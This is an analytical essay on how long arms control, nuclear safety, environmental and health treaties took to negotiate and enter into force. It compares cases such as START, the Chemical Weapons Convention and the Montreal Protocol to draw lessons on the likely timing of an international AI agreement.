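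The Soviet Union was already building an atomic bomb, and its physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach to controlling atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because a control system without the Soviet Union had no purpose. By 1948 the commission was deadlocked, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

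That was 38 months after Baruch's speech, and an agreement would have had to be working by then to have a positive margin. Of the nine agreements in the table, only SALT I, the Ottawa treaty and New START went from first meeting to entry into force within 38 months, and none of those three had to put a whole industry under international ownership.

The first Soviet nuclear test also came almost four years earlier than Washington expected. In July 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The early test probably did almost no harm to diplomacy, because the talks had already failed, and more time would not obviously have removed the reasons. The Soviet leadership wanted a bomb, and the United States would not give up its own on trust. A technology that arrives early does the most damage when an agreement is nearly complete, and these talks never came close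 to one.

### Ten days in July 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on its text in Moscow between 15 and 25 July 1963. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, say the talks took ten days, while the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says they took twelve.

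By then, the same governments had spent almost five years failing to agree on a wider ban. In the summer of 1958, a conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections if needed, could verify a ban on all tests. Formal talks opened that October, and the three powers stopped full-scale testing for nearly three years. But the United States wanted to agree on inspections at the start, while the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would be spies, wanted to settle the treaty first and its verification later. The talks collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane in May 1960. They resumed in the spring of 1961 and stalled over the same disagreement.

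In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept some inspections. The two sides then argued about the number. The Soviets would allow two or three a year, and the Americans wanted more. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer but also stopped insisting on a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries can detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance. Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they no longer needed inspections on Soviet territory, which had been the main dispute.

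The ten days cover only the last step. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed an atmospheric test ban without inspections in September 1961, but the Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, refused. Western negotiators presented a draft covering all three environments in August 1962. The solution had therefore been available for nearly two years, and a draft treaty for nearly one, but the Soviet leader did not want a limited ban until July 1963.

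Approval was also quick. The treaty needed ratification only by its three original parties, and the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 seven weeks after signature. Kennedy had campaigned for public support and won over the military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests.

That promise shows the drawback of reaching agreement quickly. Kimball and Boese note that the treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because testing continued underground for three more decades. It also weakened public pressure for a full ban, since most people no longer saw or feared the tests. A comprehensive treaty took another 33 years. Governments could likewise negotiate an AI agreement in weeks if they limited it to what they can verify from outside, but the restricted work might continue in a form that the agreement doesn't cover.

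The United States and the Soviet Union reached their hotline agreement even faster, a month before the Moscow talks. During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to transmit, translate and deliver. The United States had proposed a direct link at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea on 5 April 1963. Technical experts worked out the details, and the two governments signed a memorandum eleven weeks later, on 20 June. It took effect at once, and the hotline, a pair of teleprinter circuits, was operating by 30 August.

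The memorandum restricted no weapons and required no Senate vote or inspectors. The two countries mainly had to agree on cables, radio relays and encryption equipment. They also had little trouble keeping the arrangement up to date. According to the Congressional Research Service, they modified it in 1971, 1984 and 1988 to improve the technology.

### Nine years for START I, eleven months for New START

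Both START treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the same two powers and let each power carry out inspections on the other's territory, but the first took ten times as long to negotiate as the second.

Some of the difference comes from a breakdown in relations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology* records that the Soviet Union refused in December 1983 to set a date for further talks, after NATO began deploying new missiles in Western Europe. The talks resumed fifteen months later, in March 1985. The Soviet side then demanded limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, and dropped that condition only in September 1989.

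START I would have been slow even without the breakdown. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that each side would keep at most 1,600 missiles and bombers, carrying at most 6,000 warheads. The treaty their governments signed in July 1991 set the same limits. So 58 of the 109 months came after the leaders agreed on the two main numbers.

Negotiators spent much of that time deciding how to count weapons. A bomber might carry one bomb or twenty cruise missiles, for example, and nobody could tell which from a satellite image. In May 1990 the foreign ministers agreed that each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles could carry up to 20 but would count as carrying 10. Each of the first 210 Soviet ones could carry up to 12 but would count as carrying 8. Negotiators also needed rules for missiles on trucks and trains, which are easy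 to hide, and for missiles launched from ships, which they finally put in a separate agreement. The finished treaty included an annex of definitions, a large exchange of data, and several protocols on inspections, notifications and the destruction of weapons. NTI thinks it is probably the longest treaty in history.

Ratification then took 40 months because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four had to become parties in its place, and Russia would not complete its ratification until the other three had agreed to give up their weapons and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine's parliament attached such serious reservations in November 1993 that the issue was not settled for another year.

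When American and Russian negotiators met in May 2009 to replace START I, most of the technical work was already done. The two sides had agreed definitions of missiles, launchers and bombers and formats for exchanging data, and their inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for nearly fifteen years. The negotiators also simplified the counting of bomber weapons by treating each bomber as one warhead. They still disagreed over missile defence and access to data from missile test flights, but they had far fewer disputes than in the START I talks. The cuts were also modest, and President Obama had made the treaty a priority in a speech in Prague in April 2009.

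Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, before accepting them in 1991 for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited verification system for AI early, with powers they can extend quickly when they have the political will. The nuclear history supports this advice, though not conclusively. American-Soviet relations were also improving in the late 1980s, so the two governments might have accepted strict inspections in 1991 even without the earlier experience.

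New START's eleven months show how long a second treaty can take when the first has lasted fifteen years, so they shouldn't be used to forecast a first AI treaty between the United States and China. Even this quick negotiation missed its deadline. START I expired on 5 December 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. New START was signed four months after that date and entered into force fourteen months after it, and there were no inspections in the meantime.

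New START had a ten-year term, with an option to extend it once by up to five years. The first Trump administration wanted a broader treaty that would include China, and its talks with Russia in late 2020 on a short extension failed. President Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Russia to extend the treaty by the full five years. With both governments now willing, the extension took effect on 3 February, two weeks after he took office.

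The United States and Russia could not extend New START again. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation, including inspections. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the treaty's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but this did not lead to a binding agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Future negotiators could reuse the treaty's definitions and procedures, but the inspectors' experience is harder to preserve. If China joined the talks, much of the old text would have to change, because China's forces differ from the American and Russian forces it was written for.

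### Why chemical weapons took longer than biological ones

Diplomats initially discussed biological and chemical weapons together, but in 1968 Britain proposed separating them and dealing with biological weapons first. The biological weapons negotiation that followed is a good comparison with the chemical one because it took place in the same forum among many of the same states.

The biological convention took 33 months. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the Geneva committee finished the text in less than eight weeks. The convention was quick but had no verification measures, according to a fact sheet from the OPCW (2020), the organisation that carries out the chemical convention. This omission helped the Soviet Union secretly expand its biological weapons programme after joining as one of the treaty's three depositaries.

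Governments insisted on verification for chemical weapons. Verification was much harder because many chemical weapons are made from ingredients with ordinary industrial uses, so inspectors would need access to private factories as well as military depots. AI raises a similar difficulty because companies train civilian models on the same chips that a military programme would use.

The talks advanced slowly at first. The Committee on Disarmament's *Decision adopted at the 69th plenary meeting held on 17 March 1980* (1980) authorised a working group, for that year's session only, to define the issues for a negotiation. Four years later, the group was asked to draft a ban. In April 1984 the American vice president, George Bush, presented a complete draft with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it immediately, but according to a chronology by FAS it still became the basis of the talks.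 Diplomats called it the "rolling text" because they kept adding whatever they had agreed.

Trust in inspections grew through practice and a change in Soviet policy. In November 1983, fifty diplomats from 30 countries visited an American plant in Utah for destroying chemical weapons, but the Soviet Union declined the invitation. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections, which allow one party to demand an inspection of any suspect site in another party's territory, with no right of refusal. Two months later, foreign delegations viewed munitions on a Soviet base. The United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical factory in 1989, and other countries then held their own.

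Even then, agreement was more than three years away. On 22 June 1992 the chairman of the talks, the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, stopped waiting for the delegations to resolve every point and issued a complete draft with his own compromises on the open questions. The United States accepted it within a month, and the conference adopted the convention on 3 September. This approach worked because most of the text was already settled. The delegations would probably have ignored such a draft in 1982.

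The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after its 65th ratification. It took effect on 29 April 1997, so the 65th ratification must have come at the end of October 1996, almost four years after the signing ceremony. The United States had pressed hard for the convention and signed it at the start, but President Clinton didn't send it to the Senate until November 1993, and the country ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect.

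Some of this time was useful. Walker, who worked on the subject for the British government, describes how a preparatory commission spent the four years after signature working on tasks the negotiators had left unfinished and building the organisation that would carry out the inspections. If 65 states had ratified at once, the convention would have had enough ratifications before its inspectors were ready. Its drafters expected this and ruled out entry into force within two years of the signing.

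### The test ban that 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. Its negotiators needed only 32 months, helped by decades of earlier discussion about detecting tests. But their entry-into-force rule has kept the treaty from taking effect for thirty years.

The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain wanted to ensure that the ban would bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the treaty had required only a certain number of ratifications, it could have bound the established nuclear powers while leaving these three free to test.

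India refused to join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and objected to a rule that it could enter into force only if 44 named states, including India, ratified it. In August 1996 India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still needed the 44 ratifications. President Clinton was the first to sign it, but the US Senate rejected it in October 1999. In 2025 nine of the ratifications were still missing, including that of Russia, which had ratified in 2000 and withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

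Requiring many states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect is risky even when almost all of them are willing. If each of 44 states had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 41 percent (0.98 to the power of 44). In practice, states don't decide independently, and two rivals can each wait for the other to ratify first.

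The other multilateral treaties in the table had easier conditions:

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | its three original parties | 2 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | any 40 states, then a wait of about six months | 15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22 states, including three named ones | 36 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | any 65 states, then 180 days | 52 |
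| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 44 named states | over 360 |

When a treaty requires ratification by named states, those states can matter more than the total number of ratifications. According to UNODA, more than 40 states were parties to the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it entered into force, almost twice as many as it required. It had been delayed because it also required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which all ratified in the first months of 1975.

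A treaty that is not in force can still influence behaviour. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. Baker counts some 300 sensor stations in the network that monitors the test ban, though on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. An AI treaty could avoid the problem of a long list of states that must ratify it by naming only the United States and China, without which it would achieve little anyway.

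### What the fast agreements had in common

Among these nine agreements, talks with more parties did not consistently take longer, although Moser and Rose found that they do in trade. The four negotiations between Washington and Moscow alone took 11, 30, 72 and 109 months, while the four with the most participants took 14, 32, 33 and 154. Nine cases can't refute a statistical study, but they suggest that the length of arms control talks usually depends more on the dispute between the main rivals than on the number of governments involved. For example, negotiators finished the biological convention in 1971 within weeks of the superpowers' agreement. Having only two parties would not by itself make a US-China negotiation on AI short.

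The Ottawa treaty was negotiated quickly partly because its supporters did not wait for the most reluctant states. At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, a group of governments agreed to seek a ban on anti-personnel mines as soon as possible, and eleven months later a conference in Oslo adopted the text. The United States took part but would not sign because the others refused to make exceptions for mines in Korea and for certain mines used alongside anti-tank weapons. Russia and China did not sign either. The treaty has no verification body. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which began with talks in 2007 and produced an agreed text in May 2008, without the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or Egypt.

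These treaties have led many countries to destroy their stocks. But the method suits weapons that many states possess, where it helps if even one state gives them up. Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few countries, so a ban without them would cover very little of it.

Several of the negotiations went faster because their scope was narrower. The test ban negotiators left out underground explosions, and the biological weapons negotiators left out chemical weapons and verification. The New START negotiators saved time by reusing text from earlier talks. That text had itself taken time to negotiate, and the narrower treaties left problems for later in the activities they did not cover.

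Leaders' interest is harder to measure, but it often determined when the talks progressed. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles. The INF talks that followed made no progress for years and stopped when the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate over these missiles separately from the dispute over missile defence, and the two leaders signed a treaty in December. The treaty went further than Reagan's offer by also eliminating shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres). Productive bargaining took up about nine months of the six-year negotiation.

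The total length of earlier talks is therefore a poor guide to how long the work on an AI agreement would take. Once leaders want an agreement and a draft exists, the remaining bargaining can take from ten days to about a year. Without leaders' interest, five more years of meetings may produce nothing. Faster AI progress could shorten the talks if it made leaders take an interest sooner, but it would also leave officials less time to prepare the definitions, drafts and trial inspections that made quick endings possible in earlier talks.

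These conclusions come from well-known cases chosen by hand, and eight of the nine agreements in the table entered into force. Many others did not. The United States and the Soviet Union spent seven years negotiating SALT II, signed it in 1979 and never ratified it. The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993, and both legislatures eventually approved it, but it never took effect. Talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear bomb material have been stalled in the Conference on Disarmament for decades. With these three and the Baruch Plan added to the table, five of the thirteen attempts would have produced no treaty that entered into force. That share is not an estimate of the true failure rate, because the added cases were also chosen by hand.

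Some agreements took far longer to enter into force than the table suggests. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests entered into force only in 1990. SIPRI also lists a 1925 convention on the arms trade that required 14 ratifications and received 16. It never took effect because many of the ratifying states had made their consent conditional on other states' consent.

### How multiple warheads overtook SALT I

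Engineers continued to improve the weapons while diplomats negotiated. SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, took only 30 months to negotiate, but in that time a new technology made its central limit much less useful.

The technology was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which allows one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first flight-tested such a system in 1968 and began deploying it in 1970, on a missile with three warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to the U.S. State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972*, and ended in May 1972, so the new missiles entered service during the negotiation.

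SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Each side could therefore comply while multiplying the number of targets it could destroy. In 1975 each side had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based long-range missiles. By 1980 the American total was unchanged, but the Soviet total had risen to 5,630, on about 1,400 missiles.

The magazine goes further and argues that the SALT talks hastened the arrival of missiles with multiple warheads, because limits on launchers encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each one. The first American flight test of such a missile was more than a year before the talks opened, so the talks can hardly explain why the technology appeared. They more plausibly explain how many warheads both countries later deployed.

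The negotiators were also able to understand the technology. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that a ban on MIRV flight tests was feasible in 1969 and that each side could have monitored it without inspectors. An official advisory committee told the Nixon administration the same. Krepon thinks both governments preferred to keep their freedom of action. The Americans were ahead, and according to a Wilson Center paper on the decision, Washington misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974: "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doubts that Kissinger was being candid, because he thinks every senior official knew the consequences at the time.

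If Krepon is right, faster diplomacy alone would not have stopped multiple warheads. But delay made them harder to remove. In 1969, a ban would have meant stopping a test programme. The two countries later agreed in START II to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles, which would have required them to dismantle or convert much of their existing forces, but the treaty never took effect.

AI agreements could repeat the mistake of limiting what is easy to count. Baker discusses rules for AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. He notes that as methods improve, developers may need less computing power to reach the same dangerous capability, so governments would have to keep updating the threshold. A fixed limit could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

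The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by banning any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it existed when the treaty was written. The convention's lists of particular chemicals only determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. When Russian agents used a novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, the convention already prohibited it, although it was on none of the lists. Member states added novichoks to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

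## How long agreements took in other fields, and how crises sped them up

Governments took more than two years to update a list of chemicals after the novichok attack, but about six months to bring a new treaty into force after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government waited nearly three days to disclose the accident while fallout spread across Europe. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to warn countries that its fallout may reach, entered into force on 27 October that year.

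### Six months from Chernobyl to a treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna organised the talks. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), its board decided on 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, to have government experts draft the agreements. Experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August and approved two texts by consensus, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September. Fifty countries signed immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

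Having an agency in place saved a lot of time. Its board could call a meeting without waiting for governments to create a negotiating body, and many governments already had representatives posted to it. One of these representatives, the Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks.

The experts also had earlier texts to work from, so their main task was to make existing guidance binding. *Multilateral conventions*, an article by Watanabe in the agency's bulletin, traces this work back to model agreements on emergency assistance that the agency circulated in 1967. In the two years before the accident, the agency also issued guidelines on mutual assistance and on reporting accidents. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention.

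The obligation itself was light. A state that has an accident must report its time, place and nature, then supply data that help other countries protect their people, such as the amount of radioactive material released and the weather conditions. It must also name a contact point that is available at all hours. No state had to close a reactor, admit inspectors or pay for damage abroad. Governments also had an economic reason to agree, since about 390 nuclear power plants were operating worldwide and many delegations hoped the agreements would restore public confidence in them.

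The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents could enter into force thirty days after only three states had consented to it, and a state could consent simply by signing. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) shows that three states consented on the first day. Others, including the United States, still had to ratify, so the convention at first bound far fewer states than had signed it. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

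The experts finished on time partly by leaving out what they could not settle. Their hardest dispute was over accidents with nuclear weapons. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of them. He then accepted an article under which states "may notify" others of accidents they are not required to report, and the five nuclear powers promised separately to report weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

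Italy wanted states to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Its expert objected that under the agreed text, the country that had the accident would judge whether it mattered to others. The conference left proposals for a lower reporting threshold to the agency's board. It also left open who should pay for the damage, although West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars.

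The head of the Soviet delegation said that his government had reported the April 1986 accident late because it had not understood its scale. If that was true, even the main legal duty, to report an accident, would not have brought the warning much sooner.

### The ozone treaties: agree first, tighten later

Governments can also save time by agreeing on weak limits that they can tighten later. They did this with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

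The first step was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985 after about three years of talks. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets a general aim and creates institutions but leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. Its parties had to cooperate on research and exchange information, but they did not have to reduce CFCs. Governments had failed to agree on reductions, so they gave the United Nations Environment Programme a mandate to prepare a protocol.

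Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Negotiators opened formal talks in December 1986 and adopted the Montreal Protocol nine months later, in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and halve it by 1999. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

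The negotiators expected the science to change, so they included an adjustment procedure. At a regular meeting, the parties can decide to tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, with an extra condition that originally required the majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision doesn't need ratification by any parliament. It takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it and binds every party, including any that voted against it.

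To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, they agreed on an adjustment and an amendment together, so the two procedures can be compared directly:

| Step | Agreed | Took effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 22 Mar 1985 | 22 Sep 1988 | 42 |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 16 |
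| London adjustment | 29 Jun 1990 | 7 Mar 1991 | 8 |
| London amendment | 29 Jun 1990 | 10 Aug 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen adjustment | 25 Nov 1992 | 22 Sep 1993 | 10 |
| Copenhagen amendment | 25 Nov 1992 | 14 Jun 1994 | 19 |

The difference is larger than the table suggests, because the adjustments bound every party at once, while the amendments at first bound only the states that had ratified them. At Montreal, industrial countries had agreed to halve their CFC consumption. The London adjustment required them to end it almost entirely by 2000, and the Copenhagen adjustment, about five years after the Montreal meeting, brought that date forward to 1996.

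A state that ratifies the Montreal Protocol agrees to be bound by later majority decisions without ratifying each one, though it can still withdraw. An AI treaty could handle a limit on computing power the same way, with states ratifying the rule once and changing the number by a simple decision when needed. Proposals for an AI framework convention rely on a similar division.

But the procedure is still slow compared with AI progress. Parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting and then wait another six months after the depositary circulates the decision, so the process takes at least a year. If AI systems' time horizon doubled every six months, it would at least quadruple in that time.

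The ozone negotiators also had advantages. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest were already looking for substitutes. From 1990, a fund helped developing countries with their costs. Korula found that European states took an average of 2.5 years to accept treaties on the atmosphere, compared with 5.2 years for treaties on river and sea pollution. She suggests that the atmospheric treaties had more media coverage, lobbying and scientific input.

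### Why Kyoto and the high seas treaty took longer

Climate negotiators followed the same plan with less success. They adopted a framework convention in 1992, agreed on a mandate for a protocol in 1995 and adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. The protocol then took more than seven years to enter into force.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for industrial countries, which had to negotiate them collectively. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* says this strictness probably discouraged some large polluters, including the United States, from taking part. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia about 17 percent. After the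 United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrial countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which did not ratify until November 2004.

Changing the targets was slow as well. In December 2012 governments agreed on new Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, but three quarters of the parties had to accept the amendment before it could take effect. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

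The Paris Agreement of December 2015 had a similar double threshold and entered into force in less than eleven months. Each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Joining Paris was therefore much less risky for governments than joining Kyoto, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

The high seas treaty, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no country, took even longer. In November 2004 the United Nations General Assembly set up an informal group to discuss the subject. Formal negotiations opened only in September 2018, almost fourteen years later. Governments adopted the text in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026, after sixty ratifications.

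One of the main disputes was over money from the genetic material of marine organisms, which companies might use to make medicines. Most of the companies and laboratories able to collect and use this material are in rich countries, and poorer countries wanted a share of the benefits. Covid-19 caused a further delay when governments postponed the March 2020 negotiating session by two years.

The table compares these agreements, counting from the formal mandate to discuss or negotiate each one:

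| Agreement | Mandate | Text adopted | Entered into force | Months to adoption | Months from adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | May 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 | 4 | 1 |
| Montreal Protocol | Mar 1985 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 30 | 16 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Apr 1995 | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 32 | 86 |
| High seas treaty | Nov 2004 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | 223 | 31 |
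| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | not in force | 42 | – |

The median time to adoption is 32 months, close to the 33 months that talks took for the arms control agreements. With so few cases, the match may be a coincidence. The range, from four months to more than eighteen years, is probably more informative.

### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its member states decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement on 1 December 2021, missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted a text on 20 May 2025. They still cannot sign it, because they deferred one of its most disputed parts to an annex.

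The annex is about pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit* describes the main conflict. Rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Nobody could then easily tell which companies had used developing countries' data, so those countries would have no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines.

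A draft annex was due at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, in May 2026. The Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all the member states supported more time instead. Another round in September ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, heard from a few delegations that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. (He was writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but the delegations' patience is easy to believe after so many missed dates.)

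The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, again without a finished annex. Negotiators reported significant progress on access and benefits and planned three more rounds for January, February and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the new target.

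Countries can sign and ratify the pandemic agreement only after the World Health Assembly adopts its annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to PAHO's *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*. The high seas treaty also needed 60, and reached that number two years after opening for signature. If negotiators meet their new deadline and ratifications come at the same pace, the pandemic agreement would reach 60 in mid-2029, more than nine years after the Covid-19 emergency began.

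Covid-19 led to another binding text somewhat sooner. In June 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, their existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not objected, without needing ratification. As with the ozone adjustments, this easier procedure saved time after adoption, but the amendments were still adopted more than four years after the emergency began.

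### When shocks speed up diplomacy

Chernobyl and Covid-19 both alarmed governments, but only Chernobyl led to a binding text within a year. The severity of the crisis cannot explain the difference, because Covid-19 killed millions of people, while the Soviet Union had reported 31 deaths from Chernobyl when governments adopted the notification convention.

The burden of the duties is a better explanation. Reporting an accident does a government little harm beyond embarrassment, whereas the pandemic agreement could affect how companies use genetic data and where they send vaccines in an emergency.

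The pandemic negotiators also had to decide how to divide scarce vaccines. The notification convention treated countries with reactors much alike, because any of them might need to give a warning one year and receive one the next. In the pandemic talks, however, governments can predict fairly well whether they will be supplying vaccines or asking for them. A rule that helps one group hurts the other and may last for decades, which by Fearon's argument gives both groups a reason to hold out.

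Pandemic policy also had an easy part, but governments had dealt with it long before Covid-19, so the pandemic negotiators were left with harder questions. Since 2007 the International Health Regulations have required states to notify WHO of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

Covid-19 also disrupted international meetings and kept health officials busy, which may partly explain why governments took 22 months to agree to negotiate, compared with 25 days after Chernobyl. The number of countries involved could matter too, since WHO has about three times as many members as there were countries at the Vienna talks.

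Nuclear safety treaties are a better test because they involve the same agency and subject but differ in how much they require of governments. Governments adopted the conventions on notification and emergency assistance on the same day, but the assistance convention took effect four months after the notification convention. Many countries needed new legislation for it, partly because it gives foreign helpers immunity from arrest and taxation. Chernobyl also encouraged a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, but it was not adopted until 1994 and took effect in 1996, ten years after the accident.

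Agreement on liability for damage took even longer. As Watanabe notes, governments adopted a liability convention in 1963, but it entered into force only in 1977 and had just ten parties in 1987. The Soviet Union was not one of them. Governments did not agree on a revised version until 1997, eleven years after Chernobyl.

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 did not lead to a quick treaty. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 nuclear safety treaty to require more upgrades at existing reactors, which would have been expensive for countries with many old plants. In February 2015 the treaty's parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

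States can be given demanding duties quickly if a body already has the power to impose them and the leading states agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council ordered every country to freeze terrorists' funds, taking much of the wording from the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. The Council could bind all states without ratification because its five permanent members, each with a veto, wanted the measure. It could do the same after an AI disaster, but not if the United States or China objected.

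These cases are better evidence of which agreements a shock can speed up than of how often a shock leads to one, because nobody has a complete list of accidents that governments discussed for a few weeks and then forgot. Incidents like those of 2026 could lead to a quick agreement on reporting AI accidents, particularly if officials already had draft definitions and contact points. Limits on what companies may build would be much harder to agree on, because most of the burden would fall on the few countries that lead in AI.

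### How much quick treaties change

A treaty that governments conclude in months may do little for safety if it requires little of them. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led a ten-year review of research on what treaties achieve, which he summarises in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, covering the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

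Only treaties on trade and finance were associated with measurable progress towards their aims. The team also compared treaties with and without procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and found that only enforcement was associated with better results. Hoffman concludes that outside trade and finance, treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort and could cause harm.

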